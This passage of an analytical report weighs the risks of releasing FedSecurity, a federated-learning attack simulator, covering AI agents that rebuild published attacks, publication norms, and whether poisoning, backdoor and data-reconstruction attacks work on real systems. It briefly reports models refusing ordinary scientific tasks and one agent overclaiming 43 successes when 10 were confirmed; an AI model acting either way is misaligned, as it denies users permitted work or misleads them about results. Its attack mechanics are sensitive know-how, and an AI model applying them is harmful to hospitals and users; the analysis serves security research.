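A package also makes attacks easier to compare. Each inventor tests an attack on a chosen dataset against chosen defences, so it is hard to tell from nine separate papers which attack would work best on a particular target. An attacker could download the nine programs, but would have to build a common system to run them in before comparing them. In *Claudini* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, AI agents with a library of earlier attacks and results devised much stronger new attacks than agents with one attack and internet access. If the same is true of federated learning, a collection helps even people who could find everything in it online.

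The third benefit is the interface for new attacks, which makes variants easy to try. Researchers who study new attacks know about FedSecurity. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (2025) cites it, for example, although a citation does not show that anyone used the code.

These benefits help most the people in the "Goldilocks zone", who can use a method but could not have worked it out. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extreme cases in which this zone can widen. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of scientists could have made a discovery, so publishing it helps even very able people. In the "script kiddie" case, someone publishes code so easy to use that people with almost no skill can attack with it. FedSecurity is close to the script kiddie case when used inside its simulation. To attack a live system, a dishonest client would have to adapt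 the code, which most beginners could not do, though a dishonest server operator would have much less work to do.

An intelligence service gains nothing from FedSecurity, but less capable attackers might. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against arguing that a release is harmless by considering only the most capable wrongdoers. A disgruntled administrator at a hospital network is a better test, and in 2023 the package could have saved that person weeks of programming.

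### AI agents that rebuild published work

The administrator could now ask an AI agent to do the programming. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *PaperBench* by asking agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code. They worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 small requirements, and scored each agent on the weighted share it met. The best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model.

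Starace and colleagues also made a cheaper version of the test, in which an AI judge reads the agent's code but the code isn't run. On this version o1 scored 43.4%. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published scores of 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Qwen used a different judge, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025. But Qwen's previous model scored 64.8% with the new judge, so much of the improvement is probably real.

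Code that looks right may still fail, and o1's scores on the two versions of the test were only weakly correlated. Scores are much lower on tests that require a finished result. Salunkhe and colleagues chose one central numerical result from each of 100 papers and counted a success only if the agent's own experiment reproduced it within a set tolerance. The best agent succeeded on 15% of the papers whose original researchers had released no code. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the strongest models might well do better.

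Two other tests from 2026 show a similar gap between partial and complete success. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 19-day event at which 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers from a large machine-learning conference. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers they examined and fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 93 tasks from other fields, such as photonics and chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, earning an average of 59% of the available credit, but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks.

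| Test | What the agents had | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues, full test | Paper, without the original code | Share of requirements met | 21% (2025) |
| The same test, code only | Paper, without the original code | Share of requirements for which the code looks right | 93% (2026) |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper, code, data and trained model | Papers whose main result the agent obtained | 41% |
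| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper and public data, no code | Papers whose main result the agent obtained | 15% |
| Wu and colleagues | Paper and scientific software | Tasks with more than 90% of the credit | 14% |

### What agents change for an attacker

None of these scores is specific to attacks on federated learning, and an attacker's task is easier than the tests in several ways. The attacker only needs an attack that works, and it does not have to match a published number. Many of the methods are also short. FedSecurity's flipping mode is one line of arithmetic, while Starace and colleagues estimate that each paper in their test would take a human expert at least several days. An attacker's agent can also copy any code it finds, whereas Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of their 646 runs because the agents had used forbidden sources.

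Familiar attacks should be even easier for agents to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that agents may have seen the original code during training, which would inflate their benchmark scores. An attacker would still benefit, because memorised code works as well as new code. An agent is more likely to have memorised a well-known attack from 2020 than a method from last year's conference.

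Cost is not much of an obstacle either. The runs by Salunkhe and colleagues cost $12.21 each on average, and about one in ten of those without released code succeeded, or roughly $124 per success if those runs cost the same as the others. Providers can make their models refuse such work, but some models rarely refuse. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Fable 5 refused 14% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 refused 12%, even though these were ordinary scientific experiments. The other eight models refused none. Qwen has also released the weights of the model on which Qwen3.8-Max is based, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without a provider, though its 2.4 trillion parameters require far more than a home computer.

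An attacker's harder problem is knowing whether the agent has succeeded. The most common mistake, found in 63 of the 400 attempts that Salunkhe and colleagues studied, was that the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successes, but the researchers' AI auditor confirmed only 10. An expert might notice that a program doesn't work, but a beginner might believe the agent and try a useless attack on a real system.

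Trying again with other agents helps less than one might expect, because agents tend to fail at the same tasks. Wu and colleagues tested ten agents on 93 tasks, and all ten failed on 71 of them. If the agents had succeeded independently, at the same individual rates, all ten would have failed on only about 38.

A simulator helps with this problem because it contains a working version of each attack to compare with the agent's version, and a test system that shows what the attack does. Testing is therefore probably the part of FedSecurity that agents have replaced least. They may replace that too, because they can also build federated systems. *Helmsman* (2025) describes a group of agents that design and write a complete federated learning system from a user's description. *FedReady* (2026) lists several related projects, including one in which coding agents propose and test changes to the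 training method inside an existing federation.

Agents also make released code more useful. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) traces scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun researchers' published code. No agent scored above 21% on its hardest tasks in 2024, but a model from late 2025 reached 78%, and the test's maintainers now consider it solved. In the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, the strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers with code, data and a trained model, 27% of those with code but no trained model, and 12% of those without code. The three groups contained different papers, so the missing code may not explain the whole drop. Still, an agent with code seems considerably more likely to succeed than one with only the paper.

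Agents reduce the added risk of a release by letting more people rebuild an attack from a paper, but increase it by letting more people use a package that was previously too difficult for them. For sign flipping and label flipping, the reduction surely matters more, because these attacks are so simple that a package adds almost nothing. It is harder to tell which effect matters more for data reconstruction, because the code is more complicated but at least one good version was already public.

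For a new and complicated attack, withholding the code still provides some protection, though it may not last. *Paper2Code* (2025) describes a system that writes a code repository from a paper, and only 0.81% of the lines needed minor fixes before the code would run. As such systems improve, the important decision becomes whether to publish the paper. Publishing the full method but withholding the code mostly protects against people who do not have a good coding agent. Withholding the method too would protect against more people, but other researchers could not then check the attack or learn from it.

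### "Someone else would publish it"

Developers can defend a release by arguing that it hardly matters because the same material is already public or soon will be. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set aside both versions of this argument and instead choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow.

The prediction that someone else will publish an attack can be self-fulfilling. Suppose ten groups have each discovered the same dangerous attack, and each would rather nobody published it. If every group expects another to publish, each may decide that its own silence would achieve nothing. All ten then publish, which makes their predictions correct but is the outcome they wanted to avoid.

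Shevlane and Dafoe mention a related case from 2019. After OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to demonstrate that a malicious person could easily have done the same. They showed that two trained students could rebuild the model, but not that most would-be attackers could, and their release meant those attackers no longer needed to.

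A field-wide rule can work even if some groups ignore it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the ten groups has an independent 20% chance of publishing within a year. If one group decides not to publish, there is still an 87% chance that at least one of the other nine will. If a rule also stops eight of those nine from publishing, the chance falls to 20%. But if the remaining group is certain to publish, the rule can at most delay publication. The case for restraint therefore depends on how many groups could publish and how many of them a conference, funder or employer can influence.

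The reply is much weaker when the material is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude existing literature as well as expected publications. That makes sense when choosing a rule for future releases, because otherwise each small release would excuse the next. But a rule adopted today cannot make a paper from 2019 unavailable. A developer who packages that paper's attack should be responsible for what the package adds, such as easier use and better testing, but not for the method, which someone else disclosed.

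The reply also does not refute the claim that attackers could work something out for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe count independent discovery as a reason to think a publication does less harm, since no publication rule can prevent it. Sign flipping is an example, because anyone who understands averages can invent it. But an agent that rebuilds the attack in *Inverting Gradients* has not discovered it independently, because it depends on a paper that someone chose to publish. Citing agents' ability to rebuild published attacks as a reason to publish new ones would be circular, because the agents need the papers first.

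The reply comes too late for FedSecurity's original nine attacks. It would have been a strong one in 2020, before *Inverting Gradients* made its method and code public. By 2023, Han and colleagues could fairly argue that withholding their version would have kept little from capable attackers, although it would have denied less capable ones a convenient way to run and compare attacks.

The reply still applies to the new attacks that Han and colleagues invited other researchers to contribute. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging research by all the methods likely to develop from it. They point out that critics dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to control, and that later models soon began to solve that problem. By the same reasoning, if a package has an interface for new attacks, there should be a new decision about release each time someone proposes adding an attack that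 is not yet public.

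## Whether simulated attacks carry over to real systems

The argument against release depends on the assumption that an attack that works in a simulator also works on a deployed system. In a simulator, one person runs the server and every client, and decides which clients misbehave and when. An outsider who attacks a real system usually controls a few clients at most, sees little of what the other clients do, and has to wait for the server to select the ones under their control.

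### What the attack code can see

Han and colleagues placed FedSecurity's model poisoning at the server, where the attack code can see every client's model. Someone who has hacked a single phone can see only the shared model, the data on that phone and the update the phone computes.

Whether a simulated attack carries over to a real system depends partly on the information it needs. Setting a model's parameters to zero or to random values requires none. FedSecurity's flipping mode uses the shared model and the client's own honest model, and a real client has both. ALIE is more demanding because it depends on knowing the range of honest updates. An attacker with several clients can estimate that range by training each of them honestly, but the estimate may be poor. Suppose honest updates run from 0 to 2 and the attacker's two clients produce 0.9 and 1.1. The attacker would greatly underestimate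 the range and might send 0.9, which would barely move the average. An attacker with only one client can't measure the variation between clients.

FedSecurity also runs its attack code last, after every honest model has arrived. A real client that waited for the others would risk missing the server's deadline, even if it could somehow read their updates. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to several published attacks, and in TFLlib they let malicious clients see only one another's updates.

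So the simulator's privileged position is a good reason to doubt only some of its results. An outsider could carry out the cruder attacks exactly as FedSecurity does if the server selected their client and did not discard its update.

### The test on 70 devices

Han and colleagues' experiment on the Theta Network seems to answer these doubts only in part, although it used other people's hardware. They built the client software into Theta's edge nodes, which fetched data from Theta's servers. Some devices had no graphics processor and some had less than 500 megabytes of free storage, so the researchers used only a simple digit classifier. The attack replaced the models of the seven malicious devices with random values. The defence, m-Krum, kept 35 of the 70 models and removed much of the damage.

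The experiment shows that the package can run over a real network with slow connections and weak hardware. It provides little evidence about what an outsider could do, because the network's operator cooperated. An outsider would have had to obtain seven devices, alter the software on them and get all seven into every round, whereas the researchers had all of this from the start.

It is unclear whether any device misbehaved. If the test followed the package's usual design, the seven devices trained honestly and sent their models to the server, where the attack code overwrote them. Han and colleagues describe no other arrangement for this test. A more informative experiment would let a separate team enrol its own devices, without access to the server, and measure how much damage the team could do before the operator noticed.

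### How often an attacker takes part

In March 2026 Chen and colleagues published a broader critique of simulated poisoning. They identify three gaps between research and practice: unrealistic assumptions about attackers, clients that resemble each other too closely, and measures of success that hide an attack's failures.

Chen and colleagues object that many studies make 20% to 50% of clients malicious and have them take part in every round, or in whichever rounds suit the attack. Some studies also let attackers send greatly enlarged updates, which a server can easily spot unless secure aggregation hides them. Chen and colleagues instead propose an attacker who controls 1% to 10% of clients, takes part only when the server happens to choose one of them, and does not enlarge updates.

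They support this with two calculations, both for a system with 100 clients in which the server picks ten at random each round. In the first, the attacker wants at least four of the ten places, with 99% probability. Chen and colleagues say that this takes at least 71 malicious clients. The figure matches the binomial formula, in which $p$ is the malicious share of all clients and $X$ is the number of places they get:

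$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

With $p = 0.71$ the probability is 99.1%, and with $p = 0.70$ it is just under 99%. But this formula treats the ten places as independent draws, so one client could fill two of them. A server that picks ten different clients is sampling without replacement. With $m$ malicious clients, the correct formula is

$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \frac{\binom{m}{k}\binom{100-m}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

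The answer is then 69, because 69 malicious clients give 99.1% and 68 give 98.9%. The error is small and doesn't affect the argument.

A bigger problem is that few attackers need four places in 99% of rounds. The single-round backdoor in the BackFed tests needed only one round in which the attacker had enough places. An attacker with ten of the 100 clients gets at least four places in about 0.8% of rounds, which is about four rounds in a training run of 500 and 16 in a run of 2,000.

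The second calculation concerns an attack that lasts five rounds. A particular client has a one in ten chance of selection in each round, so its chance of selection in five given rounds is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. Chen and colleagues call such an attack "almost impossible". Their figure is right for one client working alone. But several malicious clients can cooperate, and then the attack continues as long as the server picks at least one of them each time. With ten malicious clients, the chance of that in a single round is

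$$1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.67$$

and the chance in five given rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13.5%. That is more than 13,000 times the published figure. The attacker also doesn't have to succeed in any particular five rounds, and can simply wait for a suitable run:

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Chance of at least one place in a round | Chance in five given rounds | Average wait for five in a row |
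|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | About 111,000 rounds |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% | About 135 rounds |
| 10 | 67% | 13.5% | About 19 rounds |

Chen and colleagues are right that assuming an attacker takes part in every round exaggerates the threat. An attacker with 10% of clients has none selected in a third of rounds, and honest updates in those rounds can undo some of the damage. But random selection is a serious obstacle only for an attacker near the bottom of the range Chen and colleagues propose.

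### Backdoors under less tidy conditions

Chen and colleagues use TFLlib to test the effect of the other two gaps. They simulate 100 clients, and the server selects ten in each round. In the "ideal" setting, clients work at the same speed, never lose their connection and hold similar data, except in the FEMNIST dataset, which keeps its natural division by writer. In the "practical" setting, clients have different mixtures of data, slower clients do less training, and badly connected ones are more likely to miss the deadline.

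Chen and colleagues also changed how they scored backdoors. Researchers usually report the success rate after the last round, so an attack whose success swings between 10% and 90% can look excellent if training stops at a high point. TFLlib instead averages the success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, records how much it fluctuates, and checks whether the model still works on ordinary inputs. A backdoor that ruins ordinary accuracy has probably failed, because an operator is likely to investigate a model that has suddenly become inaccurate.

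They tested six backdoors on images and four on text and tables, with malicious shares of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10%. In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results were much more varied:

| Dataset | Results in the practical setting |
|---|---|
| Texas100 (hospital discharge records) | EdgeCase stayed effective at every malicious share; DBA, Replace and Neurotoxin did much worse |
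| Purchase100 (shopping records) | DBA did well at one malicious share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed there; Replace largely failed |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | Several attacks still did well, but some fluctuated widely |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | Some otherwise successful attacks fluctuated widely |
| IMDB and AGNews (film reviews and news) | Several attacks still did well, the stronger ones with little loss of ordinary accuracy |

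FedSecurity also includes EdgeCase, which uses rare examples, and Replace, which replaces the whole shared model. DBA splits the trigger among several clients, and Neurotoxin targets parameters that honest clients' training rarely changes.

The hospital data are the most worrying case, because one of FedSecurity's two backdoors kept working on them under the more realistic conditions. The other did poorly, and an attacker who picked a method by its published success rate could easily have chosen the wrong one. Adding malicious clients would not reliably have helped, because in several cases success fell as their share rose.

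These results support a cautious version of the third premise, that some simulated backdoors would probably work on some real systems, though it is hard to predict which. This uncertainty makes a simulator less useful to someone who wants an attack that works immediately, but it gives a patient attacker more reason to test attacks in simulation on data like the target's.

The study also has limits. Chen and colleagues plot the backdoor results without giving the underlying numbers, and leave out their results for untargeted attacks because these were incomplete. They don't specify important attack settings, such as the triggers and the fraction of data each attacker poisoned. They also used no robust aggregation, so a server with a good defence might have stopped attacks that succeeded here.

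It is also unclear what caused the difference between the two settings. Chen and colleagues partly attribute it to random selection and small numbers of attackers, but when they define the settings, they mention only differences in data, speed and connection. If attackers faced random selection in both settings, random selection cannot explain the difference. Replace's failure may have a separate cause. The original attack works by enlarging the malicious update, which the proposed threat model rules out. If Chen and colleagues applied that rule to Replace, they disabled the feature that makes it work, so it would be expected to fail.

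### Systems with millions of phones

Five years earlier, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) made a similar case about untargeted poisoning. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs one of the largest federated systems. The team pointed out that some published attacks assumed control of 25% of clients. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones.

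Shejwalkar and colleagues consider much smaller shares of compromised phones practical. An attacker who only feeds false data to phones might reach 0.1% of them. One who tampers with updates has to break into each phone and might reach 0.01%. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, but would also have to evade security software and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. They add that anyone with so many hacked phones could instead use them for bank fraud or to steal passwords.

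The cost depends heavily on how many phones take part. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The Japanese Gboard run drew on 35.5 million available phones, and 0.01% of those, or 3,550 phones, would cost less than $90,000. The engineering would cost more, but a government or a determined competitor could afford both.

The researchers simulated these attacks against plain averaging and several robust rules. The largest test, FEMNIST, had 34,000 clients, and the server chose 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the damage under plain averaging. In the introduction, accuracy falls by 10 percentage points when 0.01% of clients tamper with their updates and by 2 points when 0.1% use false data. In the results section, the losses are about 2 and 5 points. By both sets of figures, the model still learned, although earlier researchers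 had argued that a single malicious client could stop a model from learning.

Clipping did even better, keeping the loss below one percentage point in most tests with 1% of clients malicious, about the same as more complicated rules. Limiting how much data each client could contribute also worked well against false data. If real systems use such measures, most of FedSecurity's untargeted attacks would probably achieve little against a large phone network.

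The finding about plain averages is less certain. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute it to many rounds having no compromised client. In the FEMNIST test, 50 clients were selected per round, so if 0.01% of clients were compromised, an attacker would take part in only two or three of the 500 rounds. Gboard's Japanese run used 6,500 phones per round. At the same rate, each round would include 0.65 compromised phones on average, and about 48% of rounds would include at least one. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that under a plain average, one selected attacker who sends a vast update can stop the model from learning any further.

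The paper's measure of damage also favours the defender. It compares the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack, so a model ruined in round 400 can still be scored on its accuracy in round 399. This makes sense if the operator notices the collapse and restores an earlier version, as most competent operators would. But in that case the operator's vigilance protects the system, rather than the small number of attackers. Clipping is an easy precaution that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the collapse.

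They assume that the operator can prevent people from creating large numbers of fake clients, and their conclusion covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy. They acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in systems with advanced defences.

Later work has partly confirmed their view. Shejwalkar's dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), repeated that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences. However, *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that carefully designed attacks also defeat newer defences based on clipping and filtering. This is consistent with the view of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because a defence that fails against a strong attacker can still be good enough against one who controls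 only the few clients an attacker could realistically obtain.

Chen and colleagues extended the critique to backdoors, but they use "practical" very differently from Shejwalkar and colleagues. Chen and colleagues allow an attacker 1% to 10% of clients, which is ten to 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Even the TFLlib results may therefore exaggerate the danger for phone networks, though they may understate it for a small group of hospitals, since one member of a group of four is already 25%.

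### Small groups of organisations

In cross-silo training, every client usually takes part in every round, so an attacker inside one organisation does not have to wait to be selected. Han and colleagues note that real systems often have fewer than ten clients, especially when the clients are businesses. FedSecurity's default experiment, with one malicious client in ten, is therefore a reasonable model of a small consortium, but a very poor model of Gboard.

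Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that these groups lack the protection of random selection, but argue that tampering with updates is still impractical. The members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay there undetected for a long time, while a dishonest member would risk prosecution. They therefore did not test model poisoning in this setting.

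False data from the members' own customers or patients had no effect in the simulation. The simulation had 50 organisations, so even when all the false data went to a few of them, the many honest members diluted it. This is weak evidence about a group of four, where only three members are left to dilute the false data if it corrupts the records of one cancer centre.

The argument from contracts is reasonable for an institution acting as a whole, but weaker for one disgruntled administrator, who may not care about the hospital's legal position. An intruder also might not have to stay long, because some backdoors work in a single round and the server in a small group is certain to accept every member's update in that round. Differences between the hospitals' patients also make robust aggregation harder to use in such a small group.

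A small group also makes it easier for members to spy on each other. Suppose there are only two. The first member knows its own update, $\Delta_1$, and can see how the shared model changed. It can then calculate the other member's update by subtraction:

$$\Delta_2 = \frac{(G_t - G_{t-1}) - w_1\Delta_1}{w_2}$$

Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because it still reveals the total of the updates. In a group of four, a member who subtracts their own update from the total gets only the combined update of the other three, which is much harder to use.

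This problem has affected at least one real project. In Sweden, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would need to return to hospital. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct another's private information from the model, though not easily. The possibility of such an attack was enough to keep the providers from extending the project. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that each project's risks are properly assessed.

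### A dishonest server

In data reconstruction attacks, the privileged access that a simulator gives the attacker is realistic, because a dishonest operator of a real system has it too. It is still uncertain whether these attacks can recover anything useful from modern systems.

Researchers have doubted for several years that simulated attacks carry over to real systems. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated the danger, because clients normally train on many images and take many steps before they send an update. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) also found, in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, that the attacks work poorly under realistic training and that even simple processing of the updates can stop them.

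Valadi and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software, so they have an interest in a reassuring answer. But they built a strong attack. They started from the method in *Inverting Gradients*, which is also in FedSecurity, and improved it by recovering statistics about the client's data that some models reveal. They also assumed the attacker knew the correct label of every image.

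Even so, reconstruction generally became harder as the models and training procedures approached those in real use. The researchers tested three models that locate objects in images, RetinaNet, DETR and YOLOv8-nano, and all three resisted reconstruction when clients trained in the usual way. YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable only when clients switched some of its layers to the mode normally used after training. The researchers conclude that such reconstruction is improbable in modern, well-optimised systems, even if a client trains on one image at a time.

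So a curious operator who ran FedSecurity's reconstruction code on such a system would probably recover little. But Valadi and colleagues also found that attacks on YOLOv8-nano could fail only because the computer stored numbers with too little precision. An operator who tested a system with an ordinary simulator might mistake that failure for proof that the system is safe. The study covers only images, so it doesn't settle the Swedish case, which involved tables of patient records. It also excludes attackers who have trained another model on similar data to improve their guesses.

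*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes other researchers' work extending the reconstruction of training data to large batches, information accumulated over many rounds, and language models. *SPEAR++* (2025) notes that many of these attacks recover only an approximation of the data. An approximate photograph may still identify a person, but errors in a reconstructed medical record could make it useless or misleading.

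The danger is greater if the server cheats. The studies above mostly concern a server that follows the rules and only analyses what it receives. A malicious server can also alter the model it sends out, so that clients' updates reveal more. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, explain why this helps. Many models contain a layer in which each unit multiplies its input by a set of weights and adds a constant, the bias. If only one training example activates unit $i$, the attacker can recover that layer's input, $x$, by dividing one part of the gradient by another:

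$$x = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_i} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i}$$

The division gives the exact answer, so the attacker doesn't have to guess. In normal training, many examples activate the same unit and their contributions mix, but a malicious server chooses parameters that separate those contributions.

Earlier attacks of this type often required an extra layer, which a client could notice. Gong and colleagues change only the model's parameter values and leave its structure alone. They then estimate the original example from the input to a later layer, using the fact that images, sound and text can usually be compressed. They tested the attack on seven datasets, including images of skin lesions and of lung and colon cancer. It remained effective against five defences, including random noise and secure aggregation. Secure aggregation alone may therefore not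 protect clients from a server that tampers with the model.

It is uncertain whether clients would detect the tampering. Valadi and colleagues cite research in which clients identified manipulated models by inspecting them or their gradients. Gong and colleagues in effect reply that clients agree on a model's structure in advance but have to rely on the server for its parameters, which change every round anyway. A hospital with a security team could look for suspicious changes, but a phone user would have to rely on the app, which often comes from the company that runs the server.

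Gong and colleagues point out that an outsider could also carry out this attack by temporarily breaching the server. FedSecurity would not give such an intruder the whole attack, because its three privacy attacks only read what clients send. The intruder would have to write the tampering code or find it elsewhere. A public package that included an attack like ARES would offer a dishonest operator much more than FedSecurity did in 2023.

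### Open networks

Some projects let volunteers contribute computers to training. Such a network may have thousands of participants, like a network of phones, but it is less protected if anyone can register under several names. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already solved this problem. They argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it deploys federated learning.

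In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, a 2025 computer vision conference paper, Xie, Fang and Gong study what fake clients could do. They criticise earlier attacks for needing information about genuine clients, and for pushing the model in different directions in different rounds, so that the pushes can cancel out. Their attack, PoisonedFL, keeps pushing in the same direction. One of its main purposes is to avoid needing genuine clients' updates, although Chen and colleagues list it among the attacks that require them.

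The supplement to the paper describes a test on handwritten digits with one fake client for every five genuine ones. In a network with 1,000 genuine clients, that would mean 200 fake ones, or one sixth of all clients. Renting or hacking 200 separate machines would be expensive, but one powerful computer might be able to pose as all 200 if nobody checks.

Of the systems FedSecurity was tested on, Theta comes closest to an open network, but its operator installed the software and supplied the data. An open network would have neither protection. Selecting participants at random wouldn't help much either, because an attacker could register more accounts to get more chances of being selected. The difficulty of an attack would depend mainly on how hard it is to register extra accounts.

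## Whether defenders gain from the release

Releasing a simulator makes deployed systems safer only if researchers use its shared code to compare defences fairly, the comparisons show which defences are weak, someone builds better ones, and operators install them. There is good evidence for fair comparison and for finding weak defences, but little for new defences or adoption.

### Fairer comparisons

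Researchers working separately on backdoors often chose different settings, so their results could not be compared. Dao and colleagues found that some studies let the attacker act in a single round, some at fixed intervals, and others continuously for many rounds. Most attack programs also added the trigger to an image after the software had rescaled it, although a real attacker could only alter the original image. The published code for Neurotoxin used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it.

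Shared code can help researchers explain why two papers disagree. The paper that introduced DBA, a backdoor attack that splits its trigger among several clients, reported that it worked better than an ordinary backdoor. But when Dao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR10 photographs with plain averaging, DBA's final success rate was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for a single fixed trigger with the same number of pixels. The original paper had assumed that the server selects all the attacker's clients at the same time. When Dao and colleagues restored that condition, DBA became more successful and lasted longer.

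Another unresolved disagreement concerns FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, clips the rest and adds noise. Zhang and colleagues rank it as the best defence against backdoors. In their tests on unevenly distributed CIFAR10 data, with several steps of training per round, it cut the average success rate of data poisoning from 55.8% to 20.3%. In Dao and colleagues' tests, a fixed-trigger backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time under FLAME, compared with 58.2% without any defence. The two teams used the same type of model, the same measure of unevenness and the same share of poisoned images. But Zhang and colleagues included every client in every round and averaged over seven attacks, while Dao and colleagues selected ten of 100 clients at random and attacked a model that had already trained for 2,000 rounds. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Because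 both packages are public, anyone can rerun one team's tests with the other team's settings.

Dao and colleagues compared only attacks and defences whose inventors had published code. Without those earlier releases, they would have had to rebuild each method from its paper, probably introducing errors.

### How m-Krum chooses

Much of the evidence concerns m-Krum. Suppose $n$ clients submit models in a round and the server believes that $f$ of them are malicious. For each client $i$, the server measures the squared distance from that client's model, $w_i$, to every other model. It then adds up the $n-f-2$ smallest of these to get a score:

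$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ models closest to $w_i$. A low score means many other models lie nearby. The server averages the $m$ models with the lowest scores and discards the rest.

Suppose ten clients have one-parameter models. Nine honest clients send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4, and a dishonest one sends −20. With $f=1$, each score is the sum of seven squared distances. The client at 1.0 scores 0.44, the client at 1.4 scores 1.40, and the dishonest client scores about 3,058. If $m=5$, the server keeps the models from 0.8 to 1.2. Their average is 1.0, the same as the average of all nine honest clients, while the plain average would have been −1.1. But the server also discards four honest models, and it would discard honest models even in rounds without an attack. If 1.3 and 1.4 came from hospitals with unusual patients,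 the shared model would learn nothing from those hospitals in that round.

The server also has to guess $f$, although in FedSecurity's sample configuration the user gives the defence the true number. Han and colleagues add that m-Krum works only if the number of malicious clients is below $\frac{n-m}{2}-1$. With ten clients and $m=5$, the limit is 1.5, so the rule tolerates one attacker. With four clients, like the four centres in the Cancer AI Alliance, the limit is 0.5 even if the server keeps a single model, so m-Krum is not guaranteed to protect such a group against even one dishonest member.

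### What FedSecurity's own tests found

Han and colleagues ran most of their tests with ten clients, one of them malicious, on CIFAR10 photographs spread unevenly among the clients. They compared three defences: m-Krum with $m=5$, the geometric median (listed as RFA), and FoolsGold. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble each other, on the assumption that one attacker's clients behave alike.

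Without any defence, replacing the malicious client's model with random values or zeros greatly reduced accuracy, while label flipping and the flipping mode did much less damage. The defences also tended to reduce accuracy when there was no attack, and the geometric median reduced it most.

With both switched on, the results depended on the attack. Against label flipping, FoolsGold helped slightly and the geometric median reduced accuracy. Against random values, m-Krum removed nearly all the damage, and it did the same with 100 clients and with evenly spread data. Accuracy also stayed fairly steady when two or three of the ten clients were malicious, more than the stated limit allows for $m=5$.

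Results for other models were less reassuring. m-Krum failed on a network trained on Shakespeare's text, and FoolsGold failed on one trained on handwritten characters; in both cases accuracy stopped improving. Han and colleagues suggest that the defences had excluded clients whose data mattered in the first rounds. m-Krum did help with two language models, BERT and Pythia-1B. Han and colleagues did not try FoolsGold on these because it has to store models from earlier rounds, which takes a lot of memory when the models are large.

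These tests are good at finding defences that damage the model, but less good at finding ones that an attacker could evade. Most use random values, and a model full of random numbers is easy to recognise. The BERT test used a backdoor attack but reported the model's accuracy, which does not show whether the backdoor still worked.

### Larger comparisons

Zhang and colleagues used FLPoison to run a much larger set of tests, covering 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training method and data distribution. The table gives averages for some of the defences they tested. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits. The last two columns cover data poisoning, mostly backdoors, and lower numbers are better there.

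| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | The same, CIFAR10 | Success of data poisoning, MNIST | The same, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| m-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
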